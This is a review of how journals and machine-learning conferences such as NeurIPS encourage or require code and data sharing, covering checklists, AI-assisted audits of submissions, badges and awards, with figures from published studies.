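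DeepMind soon gave way and promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, according to a mailing-list post by Tom (2024). Anyone could now download the program for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the trained parameters, and they had to apply. According to a Nature news report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company had originally offered only a website because it wanted to allow research while protecting its commercial interests, since Isomorphic Labs was using the program to look for drugs. The delay looks mainly commercial, though biosecurity may have played some part, which would fit with the application process.

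### What other journals require

Many journals say that they have a reproducibility policy, but the phrase covers rules that ask very different things of an author.

| Rule on code | What the author must do before publication | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | Nothing | Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research |
| Required on request | Nothing, but must answer readers later | Science, 2011 to 2017 |
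| Required | Put the code in a public repository | Science since 2017 |
| Checked | Submit code for reviewers to examine | Image Processing On Line |

The weaker kinds of rule are common among machine-learning journals. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, looked at the policies of eleven of the field's leading journals. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it. It does require a reproducibility checklist, and its editors reject a paper without review if the checklist is incomplete. The journal Machine Learning requires authors to deposit certain types of data. López-Moreno and colleagues found only one journal that verifies code after publication, IEEE Access, which covers many fields besides machine learning. It awards a badge if its staff are satisfied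 that the code runs and gives the stated output.

Hernández González and Colom (2023) surveyed 16 computer-science journals for *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management*. Three quarters reported having a reproducibility policy, but most left the checking to ordinary peer review, which in practice means one or two experts using whatever computers they have. Hernández González and Colom also state that 41.7% of the journals make reproducibility mandatory, but that figure seems to come from a question about what the rules *should* be, so it's better evidence of editors' opinions than of journals' policies. Editors who care about reproducibility were also probably more likely to answer.

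Code requirements are also rare in several other fields, though they are more common in ecology and evolution. *Toward Reproducible Computational Research* (Stodden, Guo and Ma, 2013) examined 170 journals in 2011 and 2012 and found that only 12 required code. Journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite them) were more likely to have a policy. *Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science* (2026) found that 70% of journals in that field encouraged authors to share code and 1.8% required it. In a survey of prominent biology journals reported in *A how-to guide for code-sharing in biology* (2024), 10% required analysis code. *From policy to practice* reports that 26.9% of 275 ecology and evolution journals required code, and most of those wanted it in time for peer review.

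*Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* found that, among 453 articles in eight biomedical journals, authors were 2.3 times as likely to share code if the journal required it. Part of that difference may have existed before the rules. For instance, PLOS Computational Biology made code sharing mandatory in March 2021 partly because most of its authors were already doing it (Cadwallader, Mac Gabhann and colleagues, 2022, *Advancing code sharing in the computational biology community*). A policy can also have little effect for years. *Low availability of code in ecology* found apparently complete code and data for 20% of articles from 2015–16 and 21% of those from 2018–19 in ecology journals that encouraged or required code sharing.

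The best result comes from outside the natural sciences, at the journal Management Science, which began to require data and code in 2019. For *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 700 reviewers to test the journal's articles. The reviewers reproduced the results of over 95% of the articles published under the new rule, excluding those for which they couldn't get the data or run the software.

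### Why journals don't enforce their rules

The timing of a rule matters so much because authors will usually put in a few days' work to get a paper accepted, but gain nothing from doing that work once the paper is on their CV and a stranger emails to ask for the code. The work also grows with time, as students leave and software changes. One of Zimmer's interviewees recalled a brain-imaging analysis whose code was almost impossible to run a few months after publication.

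To punish an author who breaks a promise to share, a journal would have to correct or retract a paper that may be sound, over material that few readers will request. An article in Times Higher Education, *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told*, cites a study in which only 7% of authors who had pledged to share their data on request did so when asked. David Moher, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that journals publish very little about how they monitor or enforce their rules. Authors therefore have little reason to expect consequences.

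Editors may also worry about driving authors away. Hernández González and Colom think extra requirements are counterproductive for almost all journals because they reduce the number of papers published. But an editor at the INFORMS Journal on Computing told them that authors had accepted its code requirements without resistance, to the editors' surprise, although the rules created more editorial work and slowed the acceptance of papers. Vinson said much the same about Science.

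Ordinary authors have little choice but to comply, because they need the publication and a rival journal of equal standing may have a similar rule. A company with a famous result has more bargaining power, because it can announce the result on its own website and still get plenty of attention, whereas the journal would lose a paper that thousands of people will cite. Wankowicz and colleagues accused journals of applying their policies "inequitably". Two papers, both from Google companies, are too few to show how often Nature makes exceptions, and it may also make them for obscure authors without anyone noticing. But the editors did have some bargaining power in the second case, because DeepMind evidently wanted the paper in Nature. Soon after publication, the company agreed to release the code within six months, a promise Nature could have asked for before it accepted the paper.

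## Conference rules: the NeurIPS code policy and checklist since 2019

NeurIPS publishes far more machine-learning papers than any journal, but its organisers have only a few months to choose them, and no editor checks each one for missing code. Since 2019 the organisers have relied on encouraging authors to release code and requiring them to state on a checklist what their papers contain.

### The 2019 programme

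The organisers introduced the code policy and the checklist alongside a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, several of whom helped to run the programme, describe it in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

The policy's key words were "We expect (but not require) accompanying code". It covered only accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, and authors had until the October deadline for final versions to provide the code. Reviewers didn't have to consider the code when judging a paper. The year before, the organisers had simply allowed authors to upload code with their other supplementary material.

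Even this mild policy met objections. Some researchers work with medical or financial data that they can't share, and Pineau and colleagues suggest that they also report results on a public dataset. Company researchers worried about intellectual property and code that depends on internal software. Pineau and colleagues reply that most industry papers had code by the final deadline, and that industry papers still had a higher acceptance rate than university papers.

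Other critics said releasing code is pointless when an experiment needs more computing power than most researchers have. Pineau and colleagues answer that other teams reproduced the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months. But those were two of the most famous systems in the field, and few papers attract anyone willing to use that much computing power to repeat the work. The last objection was that sharing code spreads its mistakes, so it's better to rebuild a method from its description. Pineau and colleagues agree that rebuilding is valuable but think the original code makes it easier.

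Authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a paper and again with the final version. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether the paper clearly described its algorithm, explained how the experiments were run, and defined its error bars.

### More code, for uncertain reasons

The share of accepted papers with code rose sharply. Pineau and colleagues compare it with the share at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), then the field's second-largest conference.

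| Conference | Policy on code | Code at submission | Code in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may upload it | not given | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

It's hard to tell how much of the rise in code release at NeurIPS came from the policy. Releasing code was already becoming more common, and Zhou and colleagues had found code for 28% of NeurIPS papers from 2016. ICML reached nearly the same level under a differently worded policy. NeurIPS also introduced the policy, the checklist and the challenge in the same year. Submissions grew by nearly 40% over the same period, so the group of authors changed too. To isolate the policy's effect, the organisers would have needed a similar group of papers to which it didn't apply.

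Still, the increase of at least 24 points in one year was much faster than the growth since 2016. The programme, or the attention reproducibility was getting at the time, probably persuaded some authors to release code. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of the papers.

Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 reviews. They said they had looked at it in 2,255 of those (43%) and that it had helped in 1,315. In another 3,881 reviews, the reviewer wanted code but had none. Submissions with code got higher scores, though this may be because stronger teams were more likely to have their code ready.

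The checklist was less popular, and only 34% of reviewers said that the answers helped them evaluate the submission. Those reviewers gave submissions higher scores, which Pineau and colleagues take as a sign that the checklist is useful to authors as well. But reviewers who like a paper may also be more likely to rate its checklist favorably.

Some of the checklist answers look doubtful. For 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined the measures or statistics they reported, yet for 36% they considered error bars "not applicable". Only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory, so many of the authors who answered "not applicable" must have run experiments.

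At least one reviewer reported seeing the code for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had included it. Some of the other claims may have been true, since reviewers could have overlooked a link or a file, but nobody followed them up.

### The checklist at language-processing conferences

Conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, adopted a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four of these conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to complete the form to submit, but they could answer "no" to everything. The organisers showed the answers to reviewers but never published them.

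Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" to every item were accepted less often than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these papers' authors hadn't read the questions, because giving the same answer throughout is the quickest way to complete a compulsory form. They take the lower acceptance rate as a sign that reviewers were judging the paper rather than the form. That is good for peer review but gives authors little reason to answer carefully.

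Authors of 45.9% of the submissions said that they had linked to their code. At the two conferences with data on reviewers' opinions, reviewers rated these papers 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a five-point scale, than papers without code. This was the largest difference for any item on the checklist, but the acceptance rates of papers with and without code were nearly the same. Reviewers evidently noticed the code and then decided on other grounds. If these authors exaggerated as much as those at NeurIPS 2019 seem to have done, the true share with code was about 33%:

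45.9% × (27.7 / 38.8) ≈ 32.8%

Authors claimed to have supplied code for 38.8% of NeurIPS submissions, and a reviewer confirmed it for 27.7% of all submissions. The result is probably too low, because it treats every unconfirmed claim as false.

Authors could also admit serious gaps without much risk. About 44% of submissions presented new data, and in 650 of these the authors said they hadn't described how they collected it. Nearly one in eleven of the papers with new data neither described the collection nor offered the data for download. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of these papers, compared with 39.4% of all submissions.

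Magnusson and colleagues found some evidence that authors reported more after the checklist came in, such as computing costs and the settings they had tried. But they compared authors' own answers with a manual check of earlier papers. Authors will be more generous than an outsider when judging their own work, so part of the improvement may come from the switch to self-reporting. Reporting rates also seem to have levelled off after the first rise.

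### Testing the answers

Software could check the checklist answers with less effort than a reviewer, and NeurIPS let researchers try this in 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built around OpenAI's GPT-4. For each of the 15 questions, the model took the paper, the author's answer and the author's short justification as input, and returned a rating (no issues, minor improvements needed, or critical issues) and suggested changes. Only the submitting authors saw the results.

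Authors volunteered 234 papers. Of the 78 authors who answered a survey afterwards, over 70% found the tool useful, and about as many said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were inaccuracy (20 of 52 respondents) and excessive strictness (14). For one paper, the model's feedback confirmed that "not applicable" was the right answer to the question about proofs, but still included advice to spell out the assumptions behind the paper's statistics.

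Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could game the tool. They had an AI system rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, and the tool's ratings became significantly more lenient, so the ratings partly measured how persuasive the answers were. Something similar may have happened in normal use. In 40 cases authors ran a paper through the tool twice, and their justifications tended to be much longer the second time. Some had presumably improved the paper too, but the tool couldn't check whether the promised code existed, because it didn't follow links.

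The organisers of a smaller conference, STAI-X 2026, had an AI agent test authors' statements by running their code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a form with one row for each table or figure of results. Authors entered the command that produces the result, the expected output, and whether others could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. Human reviewers decided which of the problems found by the agent to send back to the authors, who had to resolve them before the organisers would include the paper in the proceedings.

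The agent checked 133 results in 36 papers, and the reviewers sent back 20 problems in ten of the papers, including missing programs and code that disagreed with the paper. The authors fixed or explained all 20, although some results remained unverified. The authors' statements also prevented many pointless complaints. The agent's first check failed for 85 results, but for 68 of these it judged that the authors had nothing to fix. They might, for example, have already declared that the data were confidential or that the full experiment would take too long. A checklist like this is useful because someone acts on the answers and authors lose their publication if they ignore the result.

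### Did authors release less code in 2025?

NeurIPS has kept its checklist, but code availability there may have stopped rising. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers from 2021 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. They report that the share of papers with code for training or testing a model fell at all five in 2025, but their own counts are more mixed. The table compares 2025 with each conference's previous meeting (2023 for ICCV, 2024 for the others), using shares of the papers the team downloaded.

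| Conference | Training code, previous meeting | Training code, 2025 | Training or test code, previous meeting | Training or test code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 47% | 36% | 51% | 49% |
| ICML | 41% | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| ICLR | 49% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| CVPR | 43% | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV | 46% | 35% | 48% | 41% |

Training code became less common at all five conferences, but the share of papers with training or test code fell clearly only at ICCV and hardly changed at ICML and ICLR. At all five, a growing share of papers came with code for testing a model but none for training it, which leaves the training method unchecked. At NeurIPS, that share rose from 4% to 13%.

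Part of the fall may be temporary, because some authors post their code late and Hicsonmez and colleagues seem to have gathered their data around January 2026, only weeks after the NeurIPS 2025 meeting. Other authors never post it, and the team easily found repositories that had promised "code coming soon" for a year or more. A shift towards theory doesn't explain the fall, because the proportion of theoretical papers was shrinking.

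### The AuditOwl audit

Counting repositories does not establish whether their code covers the paper. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 papers with experiments from the main track of NeurIPS 2025. Their system, AuditOwl, uses an AI agent to read each paper and search its code for the part that produces each reported result. A second pass tries to refute the agent's findings to remove false alarms. Each remaining finding cites specific places in the paper and the code, and for about half of them the agent also wrote a small program to test the finding.

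The team could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. AuditOwl found that only eight had code that produced every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. Most involved missing code or differences between the paper and its code. The rest included ordinary bugs and serious errors of method.

Eleven machine-learning researchers then checked 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged two findings (1.7%) to be wrong and 10% to be either wrong or trivial. The reported problems are therefore mostly real, but the check couldn't show how many problems the agent had missed. The count of eight papers also depends on a strict standard, which a paper fails if the script for one minor table is missing. The standard doesn't test whether a paper's main results are sound, because it requires finding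 the code for each experiment but not repeating the experiment.

Readers seldom report such problems. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected reproducibility complaints that users had posted on the code pages of NeurIPS and ICLR papers. It found complaints about 1,149 of 12,686 papers, and a few heavily used programs accounted for many of the 7,553 complaints. Most research code probably has too few users for anyone to notice what is missing.

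### Why the two availability figures differ

Hicsonmez and colleagues found code for 49% of NeurIPS 2025 papers, while Iversen and colleagues found it for 87% of a sample of 100. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 79% to 92%.

The choice of papers partly explains the gap. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted every accepted paper, including theoretical ones that may have no code to release, while Iversen and colleagues sampled only papers with experiments. But this difference could explain the whole gap only if 43% of NeurIPS papers had no experiments and none of those had code. In 2019, only 9% of submissions had theory as their main subject.

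The search method probably matters more. Hicsonmez and colleagues extracted the web links from each paper, had a language model pick the one most likely to lead to the authors' code, and tried to download it. If the download failed, they counted the paper as having no code. They also searched only PDF files, so they would have missed code that authors uploaded as a separate ZIP file.

At NeurIPS 2025 the download failed for 2,067 papers, or 39%, compared with 21% the year before. The model had picked a supposed code link for 96% of the papers, which is implausibly high. The checklist printed in every NeurIPS paper also contains links, such as one to the conference's code of ethics, and the model may sometimes have picked one of these instead of the link to the paper's repository. If every failed download had been for a link to real code, the share of papers with code would have been 88%.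 Many of those papers surely had no code, but the true share could be well above 49%.

Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted their method until it agreed with a human check of 100 papers, and they believe it slightly overestimates the amount of code. But those papers came from all five conferences, so few can have been from NeurIPS 2025. The apparent fall in training code at NeurIPS is therefore weaker evidence than the similar fall at ICCV, where the share of failed downloads stayed at about 15%.

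### What NeurIPS asks for in 2026

The rules for 2026 are, if anything, milder than those of 2019. NeurIPS still makes authors complete the checklist, which now appears in the published paper, so readers can compare the answers with the code. But the organisers, who used to "expect" code with accepted papers, now "strongly encourage" it "when appropriate". The other conditions apply only to authors who submit code. They should include the training and evaluation programs and list the other software needed. In its separate code guidelines, NeurIPS also tells them to explain why if their code can't run on its own. Acceptable reasons include a need for special hardware and dependence on commercial software, as long as that software doesn't contain the algorithm the paper presents as its contribution.

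Reviewers may use the checklist, but the organisers remind them that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. This protects honest authors, who might otherwise be tempted to answer "yes". In 2019 the organisers asked whether authors had supplied code and whether reviewers had looked at it, but the current review form has neither question. NeurIPS (2026) treats reproducibility as part of clarity of writing in its reviewing guidelines, where a "superbly written" paper is one that gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results. Reproducibility also appears in the descriptions of three of the six overall scores, so reviewers can mark a paper down for poor reproducibility, but they don't have to check for it.

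Advice alone has had little visible effect on how authors package their code. NeurIPS has a guide that tells authors to include a licence and a list of the software their program needs. In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) examined repositories from papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2024. They found that NeurIPS repositories were no more likely than the others to include a software list, and were the least likely to have a licence. Authors at the other two conferences may have followed the guide too, which would hide some of its effect. But most authors still leave out the software list, even though a program can generate it with a single command.

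### Should conferences make code compulsory?

A conference could require code if encouragement gets only incomplete code, but Raff and Farris (2022) argue against this in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*. They accept that open code is useful and helps good methods spread. They are concerned about replication, because they think a result is worth little to science if it appears only when people run the original code.

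Raff and Farris argue that without public code, a method catches on only if other researchers can build it from the paper. This weeds out methods that don't work and pressures authors to correct unclear descriptions. With public code, people can use the method without understanding it, and authors can leave awkward details out of the paper. A reviewer who sees the program run may not notice that it differs from the paper's description. Raff and Farris add that code is harder to read than prose, so it can't replace a good explanation.

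Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a widely used method from 2013 that represents words as lists of numbers. Its inventors released their code, and for years other researchers studied the method by running or translating it. No one publicly documented until 2019 that the code follows different steps from those described in the paper. Raff and Farris think that if the inventors had kept the code private, failed attempts to rebuild word2vec would have exposed the error sooner.

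I doubt it would have worked that way.

Someone found the mismatch because the code was available to compare with the paper. Without the code, researchers who failed to rebuild word2vec wouldn't have known whether the fault was theirs. Failed replications that nobody hears about also put little pressure on authors. About half the authors Raff wrote to during his replication attempts never replied, and he didn't name the papers he couldn't replicate.

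Their other example is Adam, a popular method for adjusting a model during training. Neither the paper nor the code explains how its inventors chose the default settings, and later researchers got better results by changing them. This shows that code can't make up for a missing explanation, but releasing the code didn't cause the omission.

Raff and Farris admit that they lack good evidence that withholding code ever helps and don't know how to design an experiment to test it. Raff's earlier results count somewhat against the idea. If releasing code made authors careless in describing their methods, papers with code should have been harder to replicate from the text alone, but he found no significant difference. Careful authors may release code more often, which could hide such an effect. The AuditOwl audit supports Raff and Farris's view that papers and code often disagree, but the agent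 needed the code to discover this. The audit also weakens their point about the difficulty of reading code, since a machine can now do much of the reading.

The computer scientist Chris Drummond goes further in *Reproducible research: a minority opinion* (2018), which, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues, argues that reproducibility isn't essential to science, that requiring code is unnecessary, and that misconduct does little harm. He also fears that conferences would accept papers on narrow technical criteria. Raff and Farris draw on a 2009 paper by Drummond for the principle that rerunning the original code is not enough to establish a result.

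A conference could avoid that last danger by asking for code only after accepting a paper, as NeurIPS did in 2019. AuditOwl mostly found missing code and mismatches, which can mislead readers even when there is no misconduct. Hicsonmez and colleagues also point out that an unverifiable record score is harmful in itself, because reviewers may reject a sound new method that doesn't beat it.

Some researchers also raise practical objections. Wolter and Veeramacheneni warn that some authors may withhold their code if conferences insist on thorough software testing. Raff and Farris would prefer conferences to open special tracks for research on reproducibility and give reviewers explicit standards for judging it. Hicsonmez and colleagues think the field isn't ready to require code and propose that reviewers check experiment logs and score calculations instead.

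Some conferences in neighbouring fields already require code, including VLDB (databases) and ASIACCS (security), although ASIACCS accepts valid excuses and didn't evaluate the code in 2026. A requirement that nobody enforces may mainly produce more empty repositories. Nearly a quarter of the ICCV 2025 repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues managed to download contained neither training nor test code.

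## Badges and awards: trials at journals and use in computer science

A journal or conference that doesn't want to make code compulsory can reward authors who release it. The simplest reward is a badge, a mark on the published paper showing that the authors met a standard of openness. Authors can ignore badges, and editors don't have to reject papers that don't qualify for one. The statistics journal Biostatistics introduced badges in 2009. Psychological Science followed in January 2014 with a set designed by the Center for Open Science, an American organisation that promotes data sharing.

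### Three journals, three results

Three studies have measured whether authors share more when a journal offers badges. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared articles in Psychological Science before and after the journal introduced badges with articles in four other psychology journals. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2018) used a similar design, with Statistics in Medicine as the comparison journal. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a randomised trial at that medical journal.

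| Journal | Articles studied | Data sharing | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological Science | 2,478 from five journals | Rose from 2.5% to 22.8% (other journals: 3.3% to 2.1%) | No badge for code |
| Biostatistics | 480 from two journals | Rose by 7.6 percentage points | No change |
| BMJ Open | 160 randomised, 111 analysed | 2 of 54 without the offer, 2 of 57 with it | No badge for code |

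To earn the open-data badge at Psychological Science, authors had to put all the data they could share in an open repository and show the editors they had done so. By the first half of 2015, 39.4% of the journal's articles reported open data. A second badge, for open materials such as questionnaires and experiment programs, had a weaker effect. The share of the journal's articles reporting them rose from 12.7% to 30.3%, while the share at the other journals stayed around 20%.

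These percentages are based on what authors wrote in their articles, so Kidwell and colleagues also looked for the data. In the journals without badges, 37 articles gave a web location for their data, but the team found data for only 15 and judged it complete for six. At Psychological Science after the change, 46 articles had an open-data badge. The team found the data for all 46 and judged it complete for 38. Another 18 articles pointed to data online but had no badge, and only seven had complete data. The badge's conditions probably explain some of this difference, though authors with tidy data may also have been the most likely to apply.

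Several members of the team worked at the Center for Open Science, which had designed the badges. They acknowledge that journals did not receive badges at random, but still think the badges caused the rise. Fewer than 3% of the journal's articles had reported open data before, so an influx of more open-minded authors could explain the rise only if many of them had arrived very quickly. Many of the articles published in 2014 had also been submitted before the journal announced the badges.

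This is a good argument against a sudden change of authors, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Rowhani-Farid, Allen and Barnett (2017), in *What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?*, warn that a before-and-after study can pick up the effects of other policies, such as a funder's new rules. The four comparison journals largely control for changes that affected all of psychology, but not for anything else that changed at Psychological Science. Oddly, 27 of the 73 articles reporting open data after the change had no badge for it. Those 27 make up about 8% of the journal's articles from that period, three times the share of all articles that reported open data before the change. Perhaps the offer made their authors think about sharing and they then missed one of the conditions, or something else persuaded them. According to Rowhani-Farid and colleagues, a later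 study found that the growth had stopped by 2016.

Biostatistics printed a D on the first page of an article if the data were available, a C if the code was, and an R if the journal's associate editor for reproducibility had also used them to try to reproduce the published results. This test made the R more demanding than any badge at Psychological Science.

Rowhani-Farid and Barnett sampled 30 articles a year for 2006 to 2013 from Biostatistics, which introduced badges during that period, and the same number from Statistics in Medicine, which offered none. They estimated that badges raised data sharing at Biostatistics by 7.6 percentage points (95% interval: 2 to 15). Sharing had begun to rise before the journal introduced badges, so some of this increase might have happened anyway. They found no effect on code sharing. Over the whole period, they could get code for 14 of the 240 Biostatistics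 articles and 24 of the 240 Statistics in Medicine articles.

By the time of the study, 49 of the 76 Biostatistics articles that linked to data or code had broken links, partly because the publisher had lost supplementary files when it moved to a new website in 2017. Counting all the broken links as working made little difference to the result. The estimated rise in data sharing fell to 6.7 points, with an interval that now started at zero, and there was still no sign of an effect on code.

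Authors volunteered for the BMJ Open trial when they submitted their papers. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues randomly assigned 80 papers to each of two groups. Both groups got an email about data sharing, but only one group's email offered a badge. The team later dropped 23 papers from the badge group and 26 from the other, nearly all because the journal had rejected them. Two papers in each group had data that anyone could download. In both groups, 56% of papers stated that data were available on request.

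### Why the results differ

The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues wanted 171 papers per group but recruited too slowly. Even with all 80 papers in each group, they would have had only a 60% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 20%. With two successes in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the offer runs from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of nine. That range includes the rise at Biostatistics, so the two results don't contradict each other, but it excludes the 20-point rise at Psychological Science, which needs explaining.

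Psychology was a favourable field in which to try badges. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues suggest that psychologists were used to the idea of sharing because the movement for reproducible research was well established in their field. Psychologists' data are also easier to release than medical records, which may identify patients. Medical researchers usually need patients' consent before publishing their data, and the best time to ask is at the start of a study, so an email that arrives after the paper is written is too late. Authors at Psychological Science applied for badges even later, after acceptance, but anyone who read the journal could see the badges and plan for one.

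Psychological Science also publicised its badges much more. Brian Nosek, one of Kidwell's co-authors, told the BMJ Open team that the journal had displayed them on articles, its website and in weekly emails to readers. In the trial, authors in the badge group received a single private offer, and the others received none. If badges work mainly because researchers see their colleagues earning them, a trial that randomises authors within one journal will miss most of the effect. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues accept this and say that a proper test would have to randomise whole journals, which would be harder and more expensive.

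The use of volunteers probably doesn't explain the poor result. The team would have preferred to randomise authors without asking them, but an ethics committee insisted on consent. People who agree to join a study of data sharing should be keener on sharing than most, so the team expected any benefit to be exaggerated. Using volunteers could have hidden an effect if most of them already planned to share, but only 4% of the papers in each group earned a badge.

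The finding most relevant to machine learning is that badges had no effect on code sharing at Biostatistics, the only one of the three journals to offer a badge for code. This finding comes from one journal and a small number of articles, most of them from before code-sharing sites became popular. Still, it fits Stodden's survey, in which machine-learning researchers were more likely to cite the time needed for tidying and documenting as a reason to withhold code than to withhold data. The badge is a letter on the article's front page, which is a small reward for that work.

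### What an open-data badge certifies

The team that checked the badged articles at Psychological Science looked at whether the data seemed complete, but didn't redo any analyses. For *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) redid analyses from 25 of the journal's articles. According to *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review by Woods and Pinfield (2022) of ways to encourage sharing, Hardwicke and colleagues reproduced the results of nine articles on their own and another six with the original authors' help, but couldn't fully reproduce the other ten.

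A few wrong numbers can keep an article from being fully reproduced, so the conclusions of the ten articles weren't necessarily false. But a reader who took the badge to mean that the numbers could be reproduced would have been wrong about at least 40% of these articles. The badge certified only that the data were in a public repository. It didn't require authors to share their analysis code, and without that code a reader has to work out from the text which observations they excluded and which statistical test they ran. Gundersen and colleagues had similar trouble with AI papers that came with data but no code.

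Checking for this kind of badge is quick. In the BMJ Open trial, the researchers needed an average of three minutes per dataset to confirm that they could download it, open it and see data inside. Redoing an analysis takes far longer, so a journal that wants its badge to certify results has to find people to do that.

### Badges in computer science

The ACM, the computing society whose definitions of reproduction and replication are now standard, has awarded badges at some of its conferences and journals since 2017. It has five badges, and one paper can earn several. IEEE Access, which checks code after publication, has offered two badges since 2025. The table is based on the descriptions in López-Moreno and colleagues.

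| Badge | What it means | Do the paper's results hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| ACM Artifacts Available | The artifacts are in permanent public storage | Not tested |
| ACM Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifacts are complete, documented and usable | Not tested |
| ACM Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artifacts are also well structured and easy to reuse | Not tested |
| ACM Results Reproduced | Other people got the results with the authors' artifacts | Yes |
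| ACM Results Replicated | Other people got the results without the authors' artifacts | Yes |
| IEEE Access Code Available | The paper comes with accessible code | Not tested |
| IEEE Access Code Reviewed | The code runs and gives the output its authors described | In part |

The Artifacts Available badge is the nearest equivalent of psychology's open-data badge. It means that readers can get the material, but the program may still fail when they run it. The Functional badge requires evaluators to find the program usable. The two badges are separate, so a paper can earn either one without the other.

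The Reusable badge rewards tidy work. It is the badge most likely to help someone who wants to build on a method, and it probably takes authors the most time. But a well-organised program can still give results that differ from those in the paper, and to rule that out, readers have to look for the Results Reproduced or Results Replicated badge. Results Replicated should be the hardest badge to earn, since someone has to build the whole method again.

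The Code Reviewed badge at IEEE Access falls somewhere between Functional and Results Reproduced. The staff's check catches broken programs, but the authors' description of the output may cover only some of the paper's experiments.

At ACM conferences, an artifact-evaluation committee separate from the paper's reviewers usually does the checking. Authors choose whether to submit their artifacts, usually before publication. EuroSys, a conference on computer systems, doesn't accept a GitHub repository as permanent storage for the Artifacts Available badge. Most machine-learning researchers put their code on GitHub, but the owner of a repository can change or delete it at any time. Supplementary material can vanish quickly even when a publisher looks after it, as the broken links at Biostatistics show.

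López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study that found a link between the Artifacts Available badge and long-term availability. This is roughly as expected, since authors have to use permanent storage to get the badge. Careful authors may also be more likely both to apply and to look after their files. Even so, long-term availability helps anyone who wants to run the code years later.

The same study found that artifact evaluation was generally not associated with greater visibility for the paper. This weakens badges as an incentive, because an author who spends a week preparing an artifact for a committee gets, on average, no more attention for the paper. The reward then has to come from people who read CVs, and a hiring committee that counts papers and citations may not know what the badge means.

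Most badges also reward only the original paper's authors. SIGIR, the ACM's information-retrieval group, is an exception because it publicly names the people who review and replicate artifacts. Authors can apply for a SIGIR badge after their paper has been accepted, so they needn't prepare an artifact for a paper that the conference might reject. López-Moreno and colleagues want to let any researcher earn a badge for a published paper by checking it.

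### Awards as a stronger prize

If a badge is worth too little, organisers can offer something more valuable. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues suggest money, and cite the Berlin Institute of Health, which set aside €200,000 to divide among scientists at two Berlin research centres who released the original data behind their publications. They also propose that journals charge lower publication fees to authors who share data. Conferences could also use the awards they already give, which researchers badly want.

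CVPR, the computer-vision conference, tried a small version of this in 2026. It asked all authors to fill in a form about the computing power behind their paper, but required only the hardware section and a final confirmation, which together take about five minutes. Authors could also report the computing power used for their main result, for the strongest method they compared it with, and for the whole project, including failed attempts. They could also submit anonymised logs from Weights & Biases, a tool for tracking experiments.

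Authors who completed the cost sections could receive an "Efficient CVPR" badge or a "CVPR Compute Gold Star", both for good results with little computing power. Those who also submitted high-quality logs could become a "CVPR Compute Transparency Champion". A separate committee chose the winners by comparing papers on similar tasks, and the conference promised them special mention at the meeting and a prominent place on its website. The form did not affect whether CVPR accepted a paper.

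These prizes do little to help others check a paper. Two of the three reward efficiency, and authors could win either without releasing any code. The third rewards disclosure, but the logs go to the organisers. CVPR planned to publish only combined, anonymised figures and to delete the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference. A reader who doubted a result therefore couldn't use the winning logs to investigate it. Publishing the logs would have been more useful, though fewer authors might then have taken part. Authors could also decline to report anything if they explained why on the form, and CVPR listed competitive considerations and company policy as acceptable reasons.

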